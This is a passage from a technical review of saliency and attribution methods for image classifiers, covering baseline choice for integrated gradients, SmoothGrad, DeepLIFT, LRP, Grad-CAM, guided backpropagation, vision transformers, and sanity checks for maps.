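None of these axioms determines the baseline, which affects what the attributions explain. If we start the two-input function from (2, 0) instead of (0, 0), *x*<sub>1</sub> no longer changes, so its attribution is 0, while that of *x*<sub>2</sub> is still 0.5. The sum of 0.5 is correct because the output rises from *f*(2, 0) = 1 to 1.5. Both sets of attributions are right, but (1, 0.5) explain why the output is 1.5 and not 0, while (0, 0.5) explain why it is 1.5 and not 1.

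For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline with a class score close to zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the whole score. They also want the baseline to contain no signal, so they use a black image. Otherwise, one could alter a photograph of a microscope imperceptibly until its "elephant" score is zero and use that as the baseline, but a map measured from it would partly reflect the microscope.

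With a black baseline, the factor *x<sub>i</sub>* − *x′<sub>i</sub>* is zero for black pixels, so they get no attribution even if the network relies on them. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies a blackbird. They also mention a TensorFlow tutorial that averages the results from a black and a white baseline. This allows the blackbird's pixels to get attribution, but mid-grey pixels can now get none. A mid-grey pixel's two attributions cancel if its average gradient is the same along the lines from both baselines to the image.

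When the baseline is the mean of the training images, anything in the input that resembles the mean gets little attribution. For ImageNet, as Sarpong and Commey note, the mean is a uniform grey image, so a grey cat would get less attribution than a ginger one for the same gradients. In the DeepVis network, an input of all zeros represents this mean image and black is represented by the negative of the mean, so users may choose the mean as a baseline without noticing.

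If the baseline is a blurred copy of the photograph, features that survive blurring get little attribution. A blurred lemon is still a yellow patch, and inside the patch the original and the copy hardly differ. The attributions are therefore concentrated on the lemon's outline and the texture of its skin, even if the network mostly uses the colour. The blurred copy may also have a high "lemon" score already, in which case the map shows only what fine detail adds to that score.

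The fourth option is to draw many baselines from the training images and average the resulting attributions. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the averaged attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output for the baselines. No single colour is invisible to this method, but averaging hides what the photograph has in common with typical training images. In a linear model, the result is exactly the same as with the mean baseline, *w<sub>i</sub>* times the difference between *x<sub>i</sub>* and its average. If one of the baselines shows another tabby cat, comparing the photograph with it reveals little about why the model classifies the photograph as a cat. The image halfway between a baseline and the input is also a blend of two photographs, which is unlike anything in the training set.

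Yavari and colleagues cite a comparison by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in which integrated gradients emphasised entirely different regions of the same image under different reasonable baselines, including black, white, noise and blur. Anyone who publishes such a map should therefore name the baseline and, ideally, repeat the calculation with a second one that has a different blind spot.

### Averaging over noisy copies

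Integrated gradients can still give unstable maps. For the function max(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) with baseline (0, 0), *x*<sub>1</sub> gets all the attribution at (1.01, 1) because it is larger all along the line from the baseline, while *x*<sub>2</sub> gets it all at (1, 1.01). Max-pooling takes maximums like this thousands of times in one photograph. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that in networks with ReLU or max-pooling, a small change to the input can change the attributions disproportionately.

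SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, deals with instability by adding random noise to every pixel, computing the gradient, repeating this with fresh noise and averaging the gradients. The noise usually follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Sarpong and Commey show that the average estimates the gradient of a smoothed network, whose output at each photograph is the original network's average output over noisy copies of it.

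In the earlier example, where the ripple 0.01 × sin(1000*x*) hides a trend, averaging over noise multiplies the ripple's slope by exp(−(1000σ)²/2), which is practically zero for σ = 0.01. The trend is unaffected. But some versions take absolute values before averaging, so positive and negative slopes no longer cancel, and the ripple alone would contribute about 6.4. Sarpong and Commey add that the resulting average is not the gradient of any smoothed network.

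SmoothGrad also helps a little with saturation. In the two-input function at (2, 1), the gradient for *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1 in copies where noise pushes *x*<sub>1</sub> below 1, and 0 in the others. With σ = 1 this happens in about 16% of copies, so the expected gradient is 0.16. With σ = 0.5 it is 0.02, and with σ = 2 it is 0.31. The expected gradient never exceeds 0.5, however strong the noise, because on average no more than half the copies fall below 1. The gradient for *x*<sub>2</sub> is 0.5 at every noise level, so SmoothGrad never ranks *x*<sub>1</sub> above *x*<sub>2</sub>, although removing *x*<sub>1</sub> lowers the output by twice as much as removing *x*<sub>2</sub>.

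Strong noise removes the fluctuations that weak noise leaves in the map, but the map then describes a wide region around the photograph, including grainy images unlike those the network was trained on. Strong noise also erases from the map any fine detail the network really does use. Averaging over more copies reduces the random error in the estimate but not the blurring that the noise causes. With 50 copies and σ = 1, the estimate of 0.16 would typically be off by about 0.05.

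SmoothGrad does not satisfy completeness, so its values can rank pixels but are not shares of a score. Smilkov and colleagues combined the two corrections by averaging integrated gradients over noisy copies of the input. In the max example, this would give nearly equal attributions to inputs close to the tie.

### Passing differences or shares backward

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoid averaging. Each needs only one backward pass, but it replaces the gradient's rates with other quantities.

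DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on a reference input and records how much each node's value changes between the two. In the backward pass, its Rescale rule replaces the slope used by the gradient with the change in a node's activation divided by the change in its sum. In the two-input function with reference (0, 0), the sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the activation from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5, whereas the slope at the input is 0. Multiplying back through the function gives the attributions (1, 0.5), the same as integrated gradients.

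The two methods don't always agree. To show this, Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks with identical outputs:

*g*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub>) − 1 − ReLU(*x*<sub>2</sub>))

*g*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − 1) − ReLU(*x*<sub>2</sub>))

At (3, 1) with reference (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. The Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for *g*<sub>1</sub> but (2, −1) for *g*<sub>2</sub>. Both attributions are complete, since each sums to the output of 1. But DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance, because its ratios depend on where the network subtracts the 1, even though this does not affect the output. This is a defect if the map should explain the function, but less clearly one if the map should reflect how a particular network computes that function.

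Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score, called relevance, and divides it among the nodes of the layer below, repeating this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Under the basic rule, each input to a node gets a share of the node's relevance proportional to the input times its weight. If these products are 3 and 1, the first input gets three quarters of the relevance and the second gets one quarter. But if they are 3 and −2.9, they sum to only 0.1, and the shares become 30 and −29 times the node's relevance. The ε rule limits this by adding a small constant to the sum before dividing by it.

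In a ReLU network without biases, LRP with a negligible ε is the same as gradient times input, a result that Sarpong and Commey credit to Ancona and colleagues. This is because an active node's sum equals its activation, so dividing every node's relevance by its activation turns the sharing rule into the chain rule. A pixel's relevance is therefore its value times its gradient.

In such a network, DeepLIFT with a zero reference also reduces to gradient times input, because every reference activation is zero and the ratio at each ReLU equals its slope, 1 or 0. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline does too, because scaling the whole input scales every sum by the same factor, so no node switches on or off along the line and the gradient stays constant. All these methods then produce the same map, so their agreement is not evidence that the map is right.

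The methods can differ for the DeepVis network because it has biases. They differ for the two-input function, whose constants act as biases. At (2, 1), the node between *x*<sub>1</sub> and the output is off, so under LRP's basic rule it receives no relevance to pass on. The attribution of *x*<sub>1</sub> is therefore zero, as it is for gradient times input.

### Newer paths

Recent work mostly still accumulates gradients but changes where they are collected. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) attributes the noise in integrated gradients to the straight path from the baseline to the image, which adds fine texture as fast as coarse shape. The faint images near the baseline therefore already contain fine detail, which can produce erratic gradients before the object is recognisable.

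The method follows a path from the baseline to the photograph that adds coarse structure first. For each colour channel, it subtracts the baseline from the photograph, which gives a grid of numbers. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits this grid into simple patterns and ranks them by size. The largest patterns usually hold broad shapes, and the smallest hold texture and noise. The method adds the patterns from largest to smallest, with some overlap, and accumulates gradients along the way.

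This path still satisfies completeness, but pixel values can reverse direction along it. For example, if the difference between the photograph and the baseline is four pixels, with 1 and 0.5 in the top row and 0.5 and 0 in the bottom row, the largest pattern raises the last pixel to 0.18 and the next one returns it to 0. A pixel that is black in both images can therefore receive an attribution, which may help with blackbirds. However, the path is outside the class that Lundstrom and colleagues' repaired theorem describes.

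Kim and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet and two smaller sets of photographs, using three networks. Their main measure, DiffID, combines two tests. Insertion adds pixels in the order the map ranks them and records how quickly the network's confidence rises. Deletion removes them in that order and records how quickly it falls. DiffID is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. The ImageNet results include these:

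| Method | Path | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | none | 0.104 | 0.188 | 0.138 |
| Integrated gradients | straight line | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Manifold IG | through a generative model | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 |
| Guided IG | moves pixels with small gradients first | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur IG | from blurred to sharp | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
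| Spectral IG | from large patterns to small | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Spectral IG had the highest DiffID in seven of the nine combinations of data set and network. With ResNet18, Blur IG beat it on pet breeds, and both Blur IG and another method, SAMP, beat it on flowers. Spectral IG took about 16% longer than ordinary integrated gradients. It also had the best average score (0.669, against 0.648 for Blur IG) in a test that doesn't alter the image and checks whether the map's highest point lies inside a box drawn around the object. Kim and colleagues state that their mathematics justifies the order of the patterns but does not guarantee faithfulness. In a pilot study on text, the method came close to matching ordinary integrated gradients only with settings that made the two paths nearly the same.

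Manifold IG uses a generative model to keep the images along the path realistic, yet it scored about the same as the straight-line path. This counts against the view that unrealistic images along the path are the main source of error, although the generative model may have been too weak. The two methods that move from coarse to fine did best, which fits Kim and colleagues' explanation better.

FAMPE, a method by Yavari and colleagues, needs no baseline image. It starts at the photograph and changes it step by step to increase the network's error, which moves it towards a different classification. At each step it makes 20 noisy copies of the image, altering coarse and fine detail separately, and averages their gradients. A pixel's attribution is the sum, over all steps, of its average gradient times the change in its value. Completeness holds only approximately, and the attributions add up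 to a change in the loss rather than in a class score.

On 1000 ImageNet photographs and five networks, FAMPE's mean insertion score was 0.425. AttEXplore, an earlier method that perturbs coarse and fine detail alike, scored 0.403, and integrated gradients scored 0.222. When FAMPE also treated coarse and fine detail alike, it matched AttEXplore almost exactly, so its small gain over AttEXplore comes from treating them differently. Most of its lead over integrated gradients has another source, since AttEXplore has nearly the same lead.

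Choosing the balance between coarse and fine detail for each photograph raised the score to 0.460. But this choice relied on a shortened insertion test, so Yavari and colleagues also checked whether each map's highest point fell inside a box around an object. On average, the share of maps that passed rose from 75.4% for AttEXplore to 77.4%. Most of that gain came from one network, and on Inception-v3 the share fell significantly. They conclude that anyone who tunes a method on insertion should also validate it with an independent measure.

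FAMPE and Spectral IG can't be reliably ranked from these numbers. Yavari and colleagues report an insertion score of 0.136 for integrated gradients on VGG16 with ImageNet photographs, while Kim and colleagues report 0.309. Since the method and type of network are the same, the gap must come from the details of the set-up, and it is larger than most of the differences between methods in either paper.

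## Maps from internal layers and altered backward passes

Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad average gradients from many images. Two other approaches get a cleaner picture from a single backward pass. Grad-CAM stops the pass at a late convolutional layer, which has far fewer positions than the photograph has pixels. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation continue to the pixels but change what happens at each ReLU. They produce sharper pictures than Grad-CAM, but the pictures depend much less on the chosen class.

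### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine the channels of one layer into a single map. For the DeepVis network and the class "tabby", the steps are:

1. Run the photograph forward and keep the 256 channels of conv5.
2. Run a backward pass from the "tabby" score down to conv5, which gives a rate for every conv5 node.
3. Average the 169 rates in each channel. This average is the channel's weight.
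4. Multiply each channel by its weight and add up the results, position by position.
5. Replace negative values with zero.
6. Enlarge the 13 × 13 map to the size of the photograph.

If *A<sup>k</sup>* is channel *k* and *Z* is the number of positions in it, the weight and the map are

α<sub>k</sub> = (1/*Z*) Σ<sub>i,j</sub> ∂*S<sub>c</sub>*/∂*A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>* and *L<sub>c</sub>* = ReLU(Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>k</sub>*A<sup>k</sup>*).

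For example, two channels of 2 × 2 nodes might have activations [[1, 0], [0, 2]] and [[0, 3], [1, 0]], with weights of 0.5 and −0.25. Their weighted sum is [[0.5, −0.75], [−0.25, 1]], and setting the negatives to zero gives the map [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]]. The strongest activation, the 3 in the second channel, is missing from the map because that channel counts against the class. To show the places that count against the class, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients. In this example, that gives [[0, 0.75], [0.25, 0]] after the negatives are again set to zero.

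Grad-CAM sets the negative values in its map to zero because those regions probably belong to other objects. In a test that drew a bounding box from each map, keeping the negative values raised the localisation error from 59.65% to 74.98%.

Grad-CAM generalises CAM (class activation mapping), an earlier method for networks that average each channel of the last convolutional layer and compute the class scores as weighted sums of these averages. In such a network, every position in a channel has the same rate, so averaging the rates loses no information, and the map before step 5 divides the score exactly among the positions, apart from a constant factor and the bias. The DeepVis network has three more layers of weights after conv5, and fc6 has separate weights for each position, so the rates vary within a channel. Suppose they are +1 at the cat's head, −1 at an equal number of other positions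 and zero elsewhere. They average to zero, so the channel gets zero weight and adds nothing to the map, even if it was active only on the head and raised the score.

Grad-CAM also loses resolution, because its map has 169 values for 51,529 pixels and enlarging it adds no detail. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps missed bicycles because the frames were too thin. They also note that a map can locate a cat without showing why the network predicted "tiger cat". Neighbouring conv5 nodes are centred 16 pixels apart, but the filter and pooling sizes allow each node to respond to a patch of up to 163 by 163 pixels, so a bright spot on the map may reflect something well outside it.

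Earlier layers give finer maps, 55 × 55 for conv1, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps located objects progressively worse as they moved to earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. Nodes in early layers respond to edges and textures, which a cat may share with the sofa it lies on, and a single weight per channel cannot separate the two. Nodes in fc6 and later layers have no spatial positions, so they cannot form a map. The last convolutional layer is the usual compromise, and anyone who publishes a Grad-CAM map should name the layer used.

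### How well Grad-CAM maps hold up

On VGG-16, bounding boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps had a top-1 localisation error of 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps. Localisation error is again only an indirect test of faithfulness.

Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the maps with occlusion maps, which are made by covering one patch of the image at a time. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the regions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Over 2510 photographs, the correlation with occlusion was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than existing methods, but the comparison did not include the plain gradient, and 0.254 is a weak correlation.

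A more persuasive result came from a network that Selvaraju and colleagues trained to tell doctors from nurses. Its accuracy on new images was only 82%, and the maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Counting the images by gender would also have revealed this imbalance, but the maps gave them a reason to check. After they added male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of images the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%.

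Another experiment in the Grad-CAM paper used a photograph of a cat and a dog, altered imperceptibly so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still marked the cat, which the paper presents as robustness. The result also shows a limit of the method, because the probability of "tiger cat" was by then about 6.5 × 10<sup>−17</sup>. A map shows where the evidence for a class is, and it can be clear even when the network gives that class almost no probability.

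### Changing the rule at each ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which pattern in a photograph had caused a given activation. They kept that activation, set the rest of its layer to zero and sent the signal back to the pixels by reversing each operation. For max-pooling, they recorded which position had held each maximum (the "switches") and returned the signal there. For convolution, they used the flipped filters. At each ReLU, they dropped negative signals because they were trying to reconstruct activations, which are never negative after a ReLU. DeepVis offers this deconvolution method as one of its displays.

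Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution treats convolution and max-pooling layers the same way as backpropagation, and differs from the gradient only at the ReLU. There, backpropagation passes a signal if the node's sum was positive in the forward pass, while deconvolution passes it if the signal itself is positive, whatever the node's sum was. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, required both conditions and named the result guided backpropagation.

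For four nodes, the rules give:

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum in the forward pass | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Incoming backward signal | −4 | 5 | 1 | −6 |
| Backpropagation passes | −4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Deconvolution passes | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Node 1 was active and lowered the output, but only backpropagation reflects this effect. Node 2 was off, so a small change to its input sum would not have changed the output, yet deconvolution still passes its signal back.

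In an ordinary gradient, positive and negative paths cancel, and what remains can differ greatly between neighbouring pixels. Guided backpropagation drops negative signals, which prevents most of this cancelling and sharpens the picture. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a pixel then stands out only if at least one path connects it to the output through active nodes with a positive rate at every step. Far more pixels are therefore exactly zero, which clears the background.

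The altered backward pass no longer computes a gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two hidden nodes both compute ReLU(*a*) and the score is the first minus the second, so it is always zero. At *a* = 2 the gradient is correctly 1 − 1 = 0, but guided backpropagation and deconvolution drop the −1 and return 1, highlighting an input that never affects the score.

Springenberg and colleagues developed guided backpropagation for a network without max-pooling. Such a network has no switches, so the deconvolution pass depends on the photograph only through the strength of the starting signal. Deconvolution still produced clear patterns for the three lowest layers, but it failed for higher layers, whose nodes respond to many different patterns. Guided backpropagation worked with or without switches because it uses the record of which nodes were active for the photograph.

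### Why the sharp pictures resemble the photograph

When Grün and colleagues compared the methods, guided backpropagation gave the sharpest pictures. They saw this as progress in showing which features matter for classification. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) challenged this interpretation in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They applied guided backpropagation and deconvolution to a VGG-16 network with random weights, and both methods reproduced the photograph in fine detail even though the network had learned nothing.

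Their proof concerns a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a layer of class scores, all with random weights. As a small example, suppose a patch of two pixels has values (1, 0) and there are four filters, (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). Only the first two give a positive sum on this patch, so only they are active. Their average is (1, 0), which is the patch itself. With many random filters the same thing happens for any patch, because the active filters all lean towards the patch and their components in every other direction cancel out.

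Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters that have a positive weight in the class score, each multiplied by that weight. Since these weights are all positive and unrelated to the filters, the sum still points towards the patch. Combining the patches approximately restores the photograph, whichever class is chosen. Nie and colleagues estimate that 3 × 3 filters on a colour image need at most on the order of a thousand channels for an error below 0.1.

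In the same network, the plain gradient and deconvolution both give noise. The plain gradient also keeps the negative weights, so the active filters enter with random signs. Deconvolution keeps only positive weights but includes inactive filters, and the average of all four filters in the example is (0, 0). With max-pooling added, the switches usually point to active nodes, so deconvolution mostly uses active filters and also recovers the image, though never perfectly. Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the texture-like patterns in deconvolution's pictures.

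The theorem does not cover the trained networks people want to explain, because their weights are not random. For these networks, Nie and colleagues argue that the convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges, and that the methods recover the rest. They also argue that this filtering is nearly the same for every class, because any two nodes in the first fully connected layer have similarly distributed weights. This last inference is the weakest step, since two nodes can have the same distribution of weights but with those weights on different inputs.

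Their experiments on trained networks support the conclusion better than this argument does. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, changing the class changed the gradient map far more than it changed the other two maps. When they altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a type of fur hat, the gradient map for the top class changed markedly while the other two hardly changed. They also gave the fully connected layers random weights, which left the guided backpropagation map almost the same. This was an early form of the randomisation test for attribution maps.

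A study with people by Selvaraju and colleagues supports this. They showed 43 online workers pictures, each computed for one of two objects in a photograph, and asked which object it was. The workers were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 53% with deconvolution. Guessing would give about 50%.

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's picture by the enlarged Grad-CAM map, raised this to 61%. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that the combined picture for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes, which they consider important for that class. But guided backpropagation would draw much the same stripes for other classes, so although the Grad-CAM factor shows that the region supports "tiger cat", the fine detail adds little evidence that the stripes do.

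### What carries over to vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the photograph into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers, called a token. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between tokens, using weights computed separately for each photograph. Many of these networks calculate the class scores from one extra token, the class token.

The plain gradient and integrated gradients carry over directly because they require only a differentiable network. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of 13 attribution methods, includes both and warns that other families of methods assume network structures that newer vision transformers don't have.

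Grad-CAM needs channels laid out like the image. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) provides them for the transformer ViT-B/16 by discarding the class token and arranging the 196 patch tokens in a 14 × 14 grid. Each token is a list of numbers, and each position in the list serves as a channel. If only the class token feeds the scores, the patch tokens at the end of the network have no effect on the scores and their gradients are zero, so Grad-CAM must use the tokens from before the last attention step.

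According to *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), researchers commonly apply Grad-CAM to the output of the normalisation step just before attention, but some use attention weights or several other internal quantities instead. The resulting maps have different mathematical meanings even though they share a name, so a paper has to state both the layer and the quantity used.

Researchers also disagree about whether to keep negative values. *DEX-AR* (2026), which explains models that generate text about images, drops negative gradients of the attention weights. In LLaVA, one such model, this raised the overlap between the maps and the marked objects from 24.5 to 33.1 out of 100, but in two others the gain was 2 points or less. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) keeps the negative values to show which patches lower a class score. Dropping them may give better outlines, but it omits evidence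 against the class.

The ReLU rules can't be applied directly to vision transformers, which typically use GELU instead. GELU multiplies a node's sum *x* by Φ(*x*), the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. *DAVE* (2026) describes this factor as a smooth gate. At *x* = −1 the gate is 0.16 and the output is −0.16, so the node is still partly on and its output can be negative. Guided backpropagation's test for an active node therefore has no exact equivalent for GELU, and Zeiler and Fergus's reason for dropping negative signals doesn't apply.

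Recent methods alter the backward pass of transformers to make the attributions add up to the output, rather than to sharpen the picture. *Playing the network backward* (2026) treats the GELU gate as a constant. At *x* = −1, the node outputs −0.16, but multiplying the input by the ordinary gradient of −0.08 gives 0.08, which has the wrong sign. Multiplying the input by the fixed gate value of 0.16 gives the correct −0.16. The method also holds constant the attention weights and the averages and spreads used in normalisation.

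*HiLRP* (2026) uses similar rules to extend layer-wise relevance propagation to several kinds of vision transformer. Both methods can trace what the network took from each patch, but because they hold the attention weights fixed, their maps cannot show why it attended to one patch more than another.

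## Testing whether a map reflects the model

Guided backpropagation's pictures look convincing even though they barely depend on the chosen class, so looking at a map is a poor way to judge it. Researchers have devised several tests that compare a map with the network's behaviour. Randomising the weights needs only a few extra passes per photograph, and deleting pixels in ranked order needs tens of them. Tests that retrain the network take far more computation, so most users will run them last or not at all.

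### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, start from a simple requirement. If a map explains what a network has learned, then destroying what it has learned should change the map. For the DeepVis network and the class "tabby", their test goes as follows:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of fc8, the top layer, with random numbers and compute the map again.
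3. Randomise fc7 as well, then fc6, and so on down to conv1, computing a new map each time.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

The network has eight layers of weights, so this takes eight extra maps. The main measures of similarity are rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM). Rank correlation is calculated both on the signed attributions and on their absolute values. SSIM compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical.

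In another version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These labels had nothing to do with the images, so the network could only memorise them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. If a method gives the same map for this network as for one trained on the true labels, the map cannot explain how images relate to their labels. This version requires one additional training run.

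Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps stayed almost the same whichever layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised, both in a large ImageNet network and in small networks for digits and clothing. After label shuffling, the guided backpropagation map changed but still marked most of the digit, and a person could easily have taken it for a valid explanation.

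Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognisable after several rounds of randomisation, and the absolute values of the attributions remained correlated with the originals. But the correlation between signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

This happens because both methods multiply gradients by the image. Suppose four pixels have values of 0, 0, 5 and 5, and gradients of 1, −2, 1 and −1. The products are 0, 0, 5 and −5. If randomisation changes the gradients to 2, 1, −1 and −1, the products become 0, 0, −5 and −5. The absolute values stay the same, so a picture drawn from them doesn't change, but the correlation between the original and new signed products is zero.

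Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested this explanation by leaving out the multiplication by the input. Integrated gradients then gave random-looking maps from the third randomised layer onwards, and SSIM was about half its value with the multiplication. In a network that classifies the sentiment of sentences, the attributions changed immediately with or without the multiplication. The network represents each word as a long list of numbers, and a word's attribution is a sum over that list, in which positive and negative values tend to cancel. The researchers recommend computing maps with and without the multiplication to see how much of the map comes from the input.

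Researchers can also design a method to pass. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, compute gradient times input for every class and keep a pixel only if the chosen class gives it a more extreme value than any other class does. In a randomised network, each class is equally likely to give a pixel its most extreme value, so with 1000 classes about one pixel in a thousand remains and the map is almost blank. The method would pass even if its maps for trained networks were poor, so Gupta and Arora need a separate argument that those maps keep useful information. They argue that the gradient of a high-scoring class is correlated with the image.

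### The comparison with an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks abrupt changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network or training data, yet its pictures closely resemble those of guided backpropagation. These pictures often outline the object that the network named. People recognise objects by their outlines, so they easily mistake such a picture for an explanation.

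Convolution itself can produce this resemblance. In a network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and an output that sums the activations, each pixel away from the border belongs to nine patches, each with its own node. The pixel's gradient is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to the nodes that are on. In an area of uniform colour, the nine patches are identical, so their nodes are all on or all off, and every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some nodes are on and others are off, so the gradients differ. The map therefore shows edges even when the filter is random.

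### Disputes over the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task as well as the method. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network's map may well mark it, and a correct map for a trained network would too. We then can't judge the method by how similar the two maps are. ImageNet photographs, which often show a single centred object, may cause the same problem.

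Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks for which a trained network and a random one should give different maps. For one task, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell damaged digits from intact ones. On intact digits, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. The plain gradient also passed, so they see no reason in these tests to prefer it to guided backpropagation. Their evidence is mainly example maps, but one clear example is enough to show that guided backpropagation's maps depend at least partly on the weights.

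This is compatible with Nie and colleagues' finding that guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map when the class changes. They changed the class within one network, whereas Yona and Greenfeld changed the network. A map can reflect what a network's layers have learned to filter out and still fail to distinguish between classes.

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, also found that the network affects the result, in their experiments more than the method does. They scored how much maps changed under randomisation for three object detectors, which are programs that find and name objects in photographs. Guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and the SmoothGrad versions of both scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation scored only 1, with or without SmoothGrad. EfficientDet-D0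 has no ReLU nodes, so guided backpropagation's special rule never applies and the method just computes the gradient.

There are also problems with how researchers measure similarity. One factor in SSIM is

(2σ<sub>AB</sub> + *C*)/(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² + *C*),

where σ<sub>AB</sub> is the covariance of two corresponding patches, σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² are their variances and *C* is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and *C* is negligible, a covariance of 0.8 gives 0.8 and a covariance of 0 gives 0. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that unrelated noise therefore gets an excellent result. A program that ignored the network and drew new random dots each time would pass. The plain gradient's success may thus owe something to its noisiness.

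SSIM can also make maps seem too similar. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the checkerboard pattern in Faster R-CNN's maps kept SSIM high even when the centre of the pattern had moved. Adebayo and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM's maps for the ImageNet network did change, but its SSIM was about as high as that of the two methods that failed. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) shows that the index does not match human vision. For example, it can indicate large differences where people hardly notice any in dark areas, which make up most of a saliency map.

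The test's result also depends on the threshold. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) counts a method as sensitive to a layer if SSIM falls below 0.99, so a map with an SSIM of 0.98 passes even though it has hardly changed.

Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising the top of a network should not completely change a faithful map, because the lower layers stay intact. If those layers do not respond to the lake in a photograph, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so the map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation.

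Strong activations tend to remain influential too. Suppose one group of nodes has activations ten times as large as another group of the same size, and both feed a node with random weights. When the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group has about a 3% chance of contributing more. In residual networks, randomising one layer may barely change the class scores because the connections that bypass it stay intact. In that case, a faithful map should barely change either.

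Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but not which of two methods that pass is better. This seems right, because a map that stays identical while the class scores change completely can't explain those scores, but a map that changes more than another isn't necessarily more faithful.

### Deleting pixels in ranked order

Deletion and insertion tests check a map against the trained network. A deletion test replaces pixels with a neutral value, starting with the highest-ranked, while an insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order. Kim and colleagues combined the two tests in their DiffID score. Occlusion tests cover whole patches of the image.

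A small example is the function *f* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*<sub>1</sub>) + 0.5*x*<sub>2</sub> at (2, 1). Setting *x*<sub>1</sub> to zero first takes the output from 1.5 to 0.5 and then to 0, while setting *x*<sub>2</sub> to zero first takes it from 1.5 to 1 and then to 0. Researchers usually summarise such a curve by the area under it, here 0.625 and 0.875, and for deletion a lower area is better. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline ranks *x*<sub>1</sub> first and gets the lower area. The gradient and gradient times input wrongly rank *x*<sub>2</sub> first because *x*<sub>1</sub> is saturated, and their higher area reveals the error.

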